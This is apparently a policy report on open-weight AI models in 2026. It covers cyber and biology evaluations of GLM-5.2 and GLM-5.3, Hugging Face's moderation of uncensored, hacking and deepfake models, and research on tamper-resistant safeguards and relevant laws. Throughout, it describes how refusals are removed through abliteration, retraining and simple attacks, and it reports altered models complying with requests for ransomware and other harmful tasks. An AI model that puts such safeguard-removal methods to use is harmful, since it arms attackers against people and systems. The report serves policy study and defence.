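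GLM-5.2's low price helps both attackers and defenders. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an average of $6.12 per task with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes security researchers' concern that such prices make attacks affordable to more people. Small charities and volunteers who maintain open-source software also benefit from the lower prices.

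The Japanese institute suggests that defenders could use the test results to decide which flaws to fix first. Companies don't have time to fix every flaw, so they usually rank them by severity and by whether attackers are already exploiting them. The institute proposes also considering whether an open-weight model has exploited the flaw. It hasn't tested whether this improves the ranking.

It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders gain more from GLM-5.3. Large companies that already had access to Mythos Preview gain little, while the criminals who were shut out gain a lot. Small organisations gain the same access as the criminals, but finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone writes a fix and users install it, whereas an attacker can use an exploit immediately. Attackers therefore probably have an advantage at first, which defenders can reduce by patching faster.

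### Biology and untested risks

The main public evidence on biology is CAISI's July test of GLM-5.2. CAISI asked it a private set of sensitive biology questions and recorded whether it answered and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, as in the cyber tests.

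CAISI didn't score the answers for accuracy, so a detailed answer with a serious mistake would count as full compliance even if the mistake made it useless. The test therefore shows that GLM-5.2 discusses dangerous biology more readily than its American competitors, but not that it can help someone make a weapon.

GLM-5.2 has strong general scientific knowledge. In the same assessment, it scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, compared with 92.9% for Mythos Preview. The gap was wider on harder olympiad-style problems, where GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview scored 83.0%. A model with this much knowledge is unlikely to give mostly wrong answers to the sensitive questions. But exam questions don't test practical laboratory skills, and people who lack those skills often can't carry out a procedure they have read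 about.

To measure the danger properly, researchers would need experts to grade the model's answers. They would also need to give people a safe stand-in for a dangerous task and compare how far they get using the model with how far they get using ordinary internet access. This comparison measures marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people could already do.

The evaluations of GLM-5.3 by CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and the Japanese institute covered only cyber abilities. The model's biology skills may have improved too, but not necessarily as fast as its hacking skills, since Z.ai trained it specifically on cyber tasks. AISI likewise warns that its cyber results can't be used to judge other abilities.

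An altered GLM-5.3 needs separate tests too. Removing refusals could matter most in biology, because the official release refuses some biology questions and an altered copy would probably answer more of them. CAISI's results don't cover heavily compressed copies either, because it ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per weight, after checking that this hadn't noticeably reduced performance.

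## What do model hubs forbid, and what do they remove?

Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without consent and content designed for breaking into computers, but it hosts thousands of models that simply refuse very few requests. In November 2026 it disabled malware within about a day after researchers exposed it. It has acted much less consistently against models that their makers advertise for hacking or for sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images or videos of real people).

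### What Hugging Face's content policy bans

Two clauses of Hugging Face's content policy are relevant to hacking models. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes both in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The clauses ban content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Hugging Face promises "immediate action" against clear violations.

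Hugging Face prohibits sexual content created "without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. US Senator Margaret Hassan quotes these rules in a letter to the company (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company says it cares whether visitors consent to what they see and to how other people depict them.

Before publishing a model, uploaders must also take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, says Hugging Face changed its terms for all account holders after the regulator raised concerns about compliance.

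This duty is potentially much stricter than the hacking clauses, because it concerns what people could do with a model rather than what its maker designed it for. Models without safeguards answered nearly all the requests in Tech Against Terrorism's test, so someone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result has arguably raised the risk that the policy requires them to minimise. Whether this breaches the policy depends largely on what counts as "appropriate steps". Hugging Face doesn't appear to have used the clause against uncensored language models in general.

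### Reports, labels and gates

Anyone can report a repository from its page. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the report opens a public discussion, whereas a report about a comment goes to the company's moderation team. A public report lets the uploader respond, but it also gives people time to copy the repository before any removal.

People can also report content privately. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a Hugging Face employee, no-mad, told the owner of a Space that the company had flagged it after a private report. A Space is a web page where visitors can try a model without installing anything, and this one had forbidden material in its gallery. The owner could still edit the Space, and no-mad offered to reinstate it once they had removed the material or added safeguards. This fits the company's 2023 statement that it prefers to help people resolve conflicts and intervenes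 "only when necessary".

Hugging Face can also act on a model without removing it. According to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, it can make the model less visible on the hub, ask the owner to make it private, or put it behind an access gate. The company disables a model only as a last resort.

The mildest measure is a "Not For All Audiences" label, which makes a pop-up appear before the page. Hugging Face intended it to protect visitors from violent and sexual content they hadn't asked to see. Visitors can still continue to the page, and anyone who downloads the model through a desktop program won't see the pop-up.

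Lin and colleagues found the label on 16.52% of the uncensored models in their census, or about 1,900 of 11,598, so anyone who filters by the label to avoid uncensored models will miss about five in six of them. The figure doesn't show how many uploaders break the rules, because a model that explains how to write a phishing email may contain nothing violent or sexual, and the census included plain pretrained models whose makers had no obvious reason to label them.

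A gate is stronger because it controls the download itself, but its strictness depends on the person who approves the requests. An uploader who built a model for hackers has little reason to refuse them. Sokhansanj also observed that a third party can re-upload a gated model without the gate.

### Refusing little and being designed for harm

Stokel-Walker points out that removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean designing it for an attack. That distinction explains how Hugging Face can ban hacking tools and still host thousands of abliterated models.

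A rule based on behaviour would be simpler to state. The hub could send each model a set of harmful requests and remove any that complied with too many. This would be feasible for models that their makers describe as uncensored. Lin and colleagues put the time to install a model at ten minutes or more. At ten minutes each, one machine would need about 85 days to install the roughly 12,200 models in 10a Labs' count, and a company could divide the work among many machines.

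But such a rule would also remove unaltered pretrained models, which researchers and companies use as the starting point for ordinary products. To exempt them, the hub would have to determine whether someone had removed refusals on purpose, which again requires judging intent.

A rule based on purpose avoids this problem but is easier to evade. Moderators mostly have to infer a model's purpose from its name, model card and any examples, all of which the uploader writes. An uploader can delete the word "offensive" without changing the weights.

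### The October 2026 removal

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a GLM-5.3 derivative whose name identified it as a model for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader's other GLM-5.3 derivative, whose name described it only as abliterated, stayed up behind a gate. Its maker claimed that it refused 7.5% of harmful requests. Taken alone, these two cases suggest that uploaders may publish an unrestricted model but may not advertise it for attacks.

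Other models that were still on the hub in November don't fit that rule. One was a GLM-5.3 derivative whose makers described it as built for offensive cybersecurity. They claimed to have tested it on writing working ransomware, keyloggers (programs that record what a person types) and tools that guess passwords by brute force. Stokel-Walker also found versions of a DeepSeek model marketed for the same purpose. Hugging Face didn't answer his questions about why it had removed one such model and not the others.

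Moderators may have received a report about only one model. Or the company may give uploaders the benefit of the doubt, because "offensive security" is also the usual name for a legal profession whose members attack systems with the owner's permission. That could excuse a general hacking assistant under the clause on "unauthorized access". Ransomware is harder to reconcile with the clause on malicious code, unless the company applies that clause only to the uploaded files and not to what a model might write.

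The removal probably did little to reduce the abilities available on the hub. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of Anthropic's tests after researchers removed its safety restrictions. Two competently altered versions of GLM-5.3 would therefore likely comply with an attacker's requests about equally often, however their model cards describe them. The removal may still have hindered people who were searching for a ready-made hacking model and would not have known that a model with a plainer name could do much the same.

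Hugging Face acted much faster against the malware that researchers exposed in November. Malware is easier to moderate than an uncensored model because a moderator can point to a harmful program in the files. Its victims are also the hub's own users, while any victims of an uncensored model are strangers whom the hub never hears from.

### GitHub, Ollama and ModelScope

GitHub openly accepts material that both attackers and defenders can use. It says in its malware rules that it allows research into vulnerabilities and exploits because it considers publishing such work a net benefit to security, and that it assumes people who post it mean well. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict access to disrupt an attack already under way.

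Hugging Face's written ban on generating malicious code is stricter than GitHub's policy, but the two companies seem to behave alike. Both host many projects that could help an attacker and remove few of them, though only GitHub tells users to expect this.

GitHub is stricter about sexual deepfakes. It bans projects that are designed to create them or that promote such use. GitHub lists what reviewers can consider when judging a project's purpose: how the developers configured and marketed it, what the documentation says, which outside sites it links to and what help the maintainers give users. This review is harder to evade than a check of the name alone, because anyone trying to attract users for a forbidden purpose usually has to mention it somewhere.

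Treating hacking and deepfakes differently makes sense. A defender may need a working exploit to check whether a system is vulnerable, but it is hard to think of a legitimate reason to undress a stranger in a photograph.

Ollama and ModelScope make their own decisions, so removing a model from Hugging Face doesn't remove it from them. Ollama may not yet have known about the malicious copy that Faisal reported there in November, so the copy is weak evidence about Ollama's rules. Lin and colleagues found that ModelScope, a Chinese hub, hosted uncensored models in 2025, but this doesn't show whether its policy allowed them.

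### What happened when hubs removed deepfake models

Hubs have acted most strongly against sexual deepfakes. In May 2025 Civitai, a website for sharing image-generation models, announced a ban on all models of real people, including those that hadn't been used to make pornography. It did so under pressure from payment processors, which it relies on to charge its users.

Users had begun organising on the chat service Discord before the announcement. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they downloaded the models from Civitai and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face as an archive. Civitai had given the original uploaders a short period before their models disappeared, which also gave the archivists time to copy them.

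The ban therefore moved thousands of models instead of eliminating them. It may still have reduced their use, because people who used to find them on Civitai had to look elsewhere. Nobody appears to have compared downloads before and after the move, so the size of any effect is unknown.

Hugging Face's enforcement was incomplete. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on the hub for making pornographic images of female celebrities, many with explicit file names. After Transformer sent Hugging Face links to the models, the company removed only some of them. These were much clearer violations than an abliterated language model, because the consent rule covers them directly and the file names showed their purpose.

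The problem extends to Spaces, the tools that run on the hub itself. On 25 June 2026 the European research group AI Forensics collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of task. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports that only 3% of those that produced images or video had code to check the results, and none had code to check users' requests. According to Hassan's letter, there were nearly 500 of these Spaces, so about 15 had any such protection. The researchers used an AI model, GLM-5.2, to read the code, and it may have missed some safeguards. They then tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces with a single plain request to undress an AI-generated woman, and seven complied.

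To find out what people actually ask for, AI Forensics put its own image-editing Spaces on the hub for a week. They recorded users' requests and returned an error message instead of an image:

| Type of request | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Sexual | 73% of 1,081 requests |
| Undressing or sexualising a person in the user's picture | 83% of sexual requests |
| Involving a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests |
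| Involving a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of requests |

By these figures, about 50 requests in one week involved a minor. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual use. But they kept no identifying information, so they couldn't tell how many people made the requests. Someone who got an error might have reworded the request and tried again several times, which would raise the sexual share if people seeking sexual images were more persistent. The figures show real demand for such images on Hugging Face, but not what share of its users want them.

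Hassan wrote to Hugging Face two days after the audit came out. According to her letter, the company had acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem, but had also said that filtering requests or scanning results across the whole platform wasn't technically possible. That is plainly true for downloaded models, because the requests never reach Hugging Face. It is less obvious for Spaces, because many run on the company's own computers, although each is a separate program that may handle images in its own way.

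Hassan asked Hugging Face what the technical obstacles were and how many tools it had removed, and set a deadline of 20 August. If the company answered, its reply doesn't appear to be public. European officials were also examining the audit, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026).

Closing websites that collect finished deepfakes has had mixed results as well. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) reports that the makers of deepfakes moved out of public view after authorities and hosts shut down several large collections. More than a month after one site was seized, Shultz searched Google for its material and still found 47 results. He argues that takedowns can't stop people from making the images on their own computers with tools they have already downloaded. Takedowns can still spare victims from having strangers find the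 images, even if the maker keeps a copy.

### What Nvidia's purchase has changed so far

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promises in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the hub will support open models "from every model builder" and won't require developers to use Nvidia's chips. He says more than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face.

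The agreement had no visible effect on the hub's rules in its first weeks. ConductAtlas had recorded no change to the content policy when it checked on 21 October. Hugging Face removed the GLM-5.3 derivative about a month after the announcement, but no evidence connects the two events.

Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that the US Justice Department is asking whether the sale would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. The inquiry is about competition, not uncensored models.

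Nvidia could eventually make the hub's moderation looser or stricter. It profits when people run open models on its chips, so it has a reason to keep the hub popular and easy to use. But it also has far more to lose from a scandal than Hugging Face did alone, and removing every uncensored language model would eliminate only about one in 220 of the hub's repositories.

### The arguments over stricter hosting

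Supporters of stricter hosting argue that a hub makes altered models much easier to get, even if it didn't create them. Woodward's objection to mass distribution implies that many people who would never remove a model's refusals themselves will download a ready-made copy. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". His company sells protection against attacks, so he benefits if the threat sounds serious, but the argument doesn't depend on his opinion.

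Some evidence suggests that reach matters. eSafety reports that Australians downloaded models from hubs like Hugging Face and used them to create child sexual exploitation material, including images of real children. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found that technically skilled users of sexual deepfake forums gather in different places from less skilled users, who exchange resources across several platforms. A removal is most likely to stop people who depend on others for ready-made tools.

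Hugging Face is also harder to replace than the existence of copies elsewhere suggests. Roughly two-thirds of the uncensored models in Lin and colleagues' census were on none of the five other platforms they checked. If Hugging Face had deleted those models, some would surely have reappeared elsewhere, as the Civitai models did. But moving a model takes work, and people are more likely to move popular models than obscure ones.

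Opponents of removal reply that it mostly pushes models to places with less oversight. The Civitai archive and the small BitTorrent network that already keeps copies of abliterated models support this claim. On Hugging Face, researchers can count the models, scan them for malware and see who publishes them. If a popular model is available only on a private network, users may take greater risks to get it, and the public may learn less about it.

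The other objection is that legitimate work would suffer. Security teams use uncensored models to investigate vulnerabilities, and Sokhansanj was able to test 20 altered models because he could download them. But nobody has measured how much of this work depends on ready-made copies. Hugging Face's staff investigated the July attack with an official release of GLM-5.2, which a ban on uncensored derivatives wouldn't have affected. Skilled researchers could also alter models themselves, though skilled criminals could too.

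The strength of these arguments depends on the kind of model. Models built to make pornography of named people have almost no legitimate use, so the only serious objection to removing them is that people will upload some of them again. Hugging Face could enforce its existing rules against models that their makers advertise for ransomware without affecting researchers who describe their work accurately. The case is weakest for a blanket ban on uncensored language models, because many people use them for fiction, conversation or research, and moderators would struggle to tell them apart from ordinary pretrained models.

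A gate run by the hub, with reviewers who don't work for the uploader, could preserve some access for researchers. It would cost money and inconvenience honest users, and copies would leak, but it would stop casual users from installing a hacking model in a few clicks. Hugging Face could measure the effect by gating some models and comparing their downloads, including downloads of copies, with those of similar models it left open.

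## Can developers release weights with safeguards that last?

No published method yet reliably stops a skilled person with the right data from undoing a model's safeguards, though some make it much harder. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works best so far, but it suits biology better than hacking, and it fails when a user supplies the missing facts. Developers have more control over the release itself. They can test an altered copy before release, give defenders early access, or keep a model private.

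### Why refusal training doesn't last

Refusal training leaves the knowledge from pretraining in place, so someone who removes the refusals doesn't have to teach the model anything dangerous. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how fragile refusals are by altering 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had hardened against alteration. They tried nine kinds of alteration with many settings each, and counted only altered models that kept at least 90% of their original score on an academic test. An automated judge then rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (full, specific and convincing help). Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one alteration. Size offered no protection in a smaller set of tests, where two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.88 and 0.93.

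Further training on harmless data also weakened refusals. A company that adapts a model to its own documents can therefore damage the safeguards by accident.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model that never learned something can't reveal it when its refusals are gone. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this with weapons-related biology knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself. Their strictest filter removed every pretraining document that contained at least two of the technical terms they searched for, which was 8.42% of documents. A milder version used a small classifier to restore harmless documents in the last part of training. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

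They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filters. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but scored no better than chance on the hardest version of the biology test, which doesn't show the possible answers together.

The researchers tried to undo the filtering by training the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed, in 10,000 steps (small updates to the weights). The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly broke one of those added safeguards, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

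Ten thousand steps of training is still not much. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing power to reverse this filter would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. The text is harder to get. The biology documents in O'Brien and colleagues' tests came from a project that cost over $200,000, and they think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a good collection. However, only one person has to pay for this, because others can then download the retrained model from a hub.

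Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text and help researchers predict the effects of mutations. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected other tasks. But most of the relevant sequences are public, and retraining on them restored the lost performance for under $80, even in the largest model. Two published biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, have had viral data filtered out in a similar way, so their filters may offer little lasting protection on their own.

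Restoring a model with 3 billion parameters took at least three times as much computing power as restoring one with 650 million, so computing power could become a real obstacle to retraining much larger models.

Filters can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a harmless document may contain a few dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, which overlaps with medicine, but not in other subjects.

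The token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, in a test of whether a model has to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it.

It is unclear how well these methods would work in a flagship model. GLM-5.3 has over 100 times as many parameters as the largest filtered language model in these experiments. Casper and colleagues note that one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective, and that developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to explain why results differ.

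### Supplying the missing facts

Filtering a model's training data removes knowledge, but the model can still use that knowledge when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. A safeguard added after training could prevent this, but every defence the researchers tested failed when they both retrained the model and supplied the facts.

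How much this matters depends on what the user could have done alone. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document can also read it without a model. Casper and colleagues add that human experts search for information in their field better than novices do, so a model ignorant of a field may also search it badly, although they know of no direct test of this in large models. Filtering probably protects better against projects that need many scattered facts than against questions that one paper answers.

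### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering works best on precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It has been much less successful against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn such a tendency without precise knowledge, so removing the worst examples isn't enough.

Another reason hacking is difficult to filter for is that it relies on ordinary programming skills. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which proposes marking hazardous passages in training text instead of deleting them, lists terms that indicate practical hacking. The list includes basic processor instructions for moving and comparing data, which also appear in ordinary software. A filter that deleted every document containing these terms would also delete material that programmers need.

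Developers have a commercial reason to avoid this because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, strong coding ability is one of the most valuable things a model can offer. Models can also gain hacking ability after pretraining. Z.ai made GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 at that stage, so stricter filtering of the pretraining data might not have prevented them. Z.ai could have left cyber tasks out of the later training, but that would probably have made the model less useful to defenders.

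### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering requires a developer to train a model from scratch. "Unlearning" is cheaper because it changes a finished model, making it do badly on a chosen subject. One common method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes text on that subject and is meant to leave its activity on other text unchanged.

These methods mostly hide knowledge instead of deleting it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a test in which training on 10 unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous abilities that RMU had removed. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.

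Researchers have made unlearning somewhat harder to reverse. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on four-way multiple-choice questions about biology. After standard unlearning, the model answered 26% correctly, about the same as guessing. Retraining on 60 examples raised this to 63%, but a hardened version reached only 36% after the same retraining. However, 60 examples is a very weak attack compared with the 305 million tokens used in *Deep Ignorance*.

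### Training a model to resist alteration

Other defences try to protect refusals by preparing the model for an attack. One method, TAR, simulates harmful retraining while the developer is training the model, and rewards weights that still make the model refuse afterwards. Another, SEAM, aims to make harmful retraining damage the model's general abilities, so that the attacker is left with a useless model.

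Developers of defences against retraining often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples or steps. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps. One likely reason is that developers train each defence against a narrow set of attacks, and a real attacker can choose a different one.

Hossain and colleagues tested a published model protected with TAR. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the unprotected version's, but its score on the academic test had fallen from about 45% to 18% before anyone attacked it. Part of this drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Two other defences lowered Llama models' scores on the same test to between 7% and 9%, and the models still gave harmful answers after they were altered.

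Some defences worked against weak attacks. With carefully chosen settings, one called Booster cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attacker used little harmful data and few training steps. Neither of the two defences tuned this way kept the score below 0.82 against a full-strength attack, so they might prevent accidental damage to safeguards better than deliberate removal.

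Defences against retraining can also fail to stop simpler attacks that require no retraining. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that such attacks raised harmful compliance in protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The paper's own additional defence lowered the attacks' success by only 10% to 20%.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

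The newest approach combines filtering with training against the filtered material. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data and then used some of them as negative examples. Every 50 steps of normal pretraining, they made one update to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

They compared four defences on models with about 1 billion parameters, and measured how much medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model:

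| Defence | Medical text needed to undo it | Added loss on biology questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document filtering | 100,000 tokens | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU unlearning | 150,000 tokens | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 230,000 tokens | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2,090,000 tokens | 0.59 |

A higher loss means the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. Suppression took about 20 times as much text to undo as filtering alone, and it harmed the model's performance on biology only slightly more. None of the four defences much affected how well the model predicted general text.

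Even suppression, which gave the best result, took only about 20 novels' worth of text to undo, equal to 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Filtering alone took about one novel's worth. These figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* partly because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a small model predicts text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a larger one could answer questions. Suppression has been tested only on medicine, so it may work less well on dangerous subjects.

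### Measures around a release

Since none of these defences is permanent, a developer has to decide whether the model would still be acceptable without them. Public evidence about what developers do is thin, and some may take precautions without announcing them:

| Measure | Open-weight developers that have reported it |
| --- | --- |
| Filtering harmful pretraining data | OpenAI, Google and Meta, with few details |
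| Testing a deliberately altered copy | OpenAI, for gpt-oss in 2025 |
| Offering hosted access before the weights | Z.ai, for GLM-5.1, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 in 2026 |
| Giving defenders early access | Z.ai, for GLM-5.3 in 2026 |
| Keeping the strongest model private | OpenAI and Google |

**Testing an altered copy.** Before releasing a model, a developer can remove a copy's refusals, train it for harmful tasks and measure what it can then do. Casper and colleagues, writing in March 2026, knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such retraining tests before release. They warn that testing only the official version encourages developers to add superficial safeguards that score well but are easy to remove.

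An altered-copy test gives only a minimum estimate of the danger, but it is still much more informative than a refusal rate.

**Staged access** lets a developer offer a model through its own service first, watch how people use it and improve the safeguards before publishing the weights. Z.ai's delays with GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 are examples, though its earlier delay with GLM-5.1 may have been purely commercial.

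Offering a model through a hosted service before releasing its weights can reveal unexpected uses and weak refusals, but not what people will do once they can change the weights. Someone planning serious misuse also has good reason to wait for the download. Staged access can therefore supplement tests on an altered copy of the model, but not replace them.

Casper and colleagues describe some intermediate options. A developer could publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own servers, so that users could not run the whole model on their own. This would slow the model down because the two parts would have to communicate for every token. Attackers might also be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Alternatively, a developer could encrypt the model so that it works only with the developer's cooperation, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters.

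*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes putting sensitive knowledge in removable parts of a model. For example, training text on virology mainly updates a small virology module. The developer can then publish the model without that module and give vetted laboratories the full version. One training run produced five versions that would otherwise have needed five runs.

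In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, removing a module worked about as well as filtering the data. But the researchers used only about half a million tokens to try to restore the missing knowledge, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of it. Their cybersecurity module also learned from research papers, while the main model kept its general programming data, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer can separate practical hacking skill from coding. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which tested a related method on much smaller models, predicts that supplying the missing facts would defeat that method, just as it defeats filtering.

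Giving defenders early access to a model, as Z.ai did with its security partners, is most useful against hacking. Two weeks is enough to repair some software, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine. Data filtering is most promising for biology, so the two measures complement each other.

**Keeping the largest model private.** OpenAI and Google publish some models' weights but keep their flagships closed, for commercial reasons as well as safety. Of the measures here, only this one prevents outsiders from altering a model, as long as nobody steals the weights. It also means that researchers and defenders can't have a private copy, which Hugging Face needed during the July attack. It limits the wider supply only until another developer publishes a comparable model, which may take less than a year.

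## Should governments restrict open weights or their derivatives?

In December 2026, a hobbyist in the EU, the United States or China can nearly always publish an uncensored derivative without breaking any law written for AI models. A blanket ban on open weights would be hard to enforce across borders and would mostly stop law-abiding people. The case is stronger for narrower rules, such as testing the most capable models before release with their refusals removed, and acting against companies that knowingly host models made for crime.

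### The law in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Main rules | Is a hobbyist's uncensored derivative covered? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | AI Act duties for model developers | Almost never |
| United States (federal) | No law on publishing weights, some purchasing bans | No, though agencies may be barred from using it |
| California | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No |
| New York | RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | No |
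| China | Rules on AI services for the public | Only if the hobbyist offers it as a public service in China |

Ordinary criminal law applies in all these places. Someone who breaks into a company's network commits the same offence whichever model they used.

### The EU's test for modified models

The AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Every such developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, but models released free under an open-source licence are exempt unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks and report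 serious incidents, even if it gives the weights away.

GLM-5.3 could be on either side of that threshold. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so a model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time reaches 10^25 operations after about 42 trillion tokens, which is within the range of a large modern training run. Even below the threshold, GLM-5.3 may not qualify for the open-source exemption because of its licence. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that restrict use above a certain scale, and Z.ai's $10 billion condition looks like such a restriction.

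Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its legal provider only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If they can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^17 operations, roughly 1/70,000 of that threshold. Abliteration usually takes even less. The Act also covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which would exclude many hobbyists.

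This test measures how much computing someone used, which is a poor guide to how much they changed the model's behaviour. Abliteration can turn a model that usually refuses into one that usually answers, using far less computing than the threshold. The guidelines are only the Commission's reading of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could read it differently.

A person who turns a derivative into a public chatbot may have separate duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine.

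### US federal and state law

No federal statute governs the publication of weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, came closest. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, the rule required a licence to export closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models needed no licence, because the department thought their benefits "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models" (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*). The department never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

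The government does restrict what its own agencies use. *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies* (Chen, 2026) reports an order against DeepSeek's products. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that the order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Those agencies therefore probably could not use an uncensored DeepSeek derivative, but publishing one would break no rule.

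Congress has considered several bills:

- Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would ban importing AI models from China, open ones included, according to Just Security. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a GLM derivative made in, say, Canada.
- A bill that advanced in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). It aims to steer users rather than to forbid anything.
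- The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would set up federal evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December.

California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar. GLM-5.3 has 40 billion active parameters and would have needed more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, so even its developer, Z.ai, is probably outside both laws. California had earlier considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models partly responsible for derivatives. Just Security describes an "intense backlash" against the bill's inclusion of open models, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

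### China's rules

China's main rules on generative AI date from August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that runs such a service has to prevent banned content, and if the service could influence public opinion, the company also has to complete a security assessment and register. The rules exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, and they don't require approval to publish weights. They therefore don't cover a hobbyist who posts a derivative on a foreign hub, unless the hobbyist also uses it to run a public chatbot in China. Complying would then be hard with a model that rarely refuses.

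Chinese policy has so far encouraged open releases. The State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", but Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

### The mid-2026 debate over a ban

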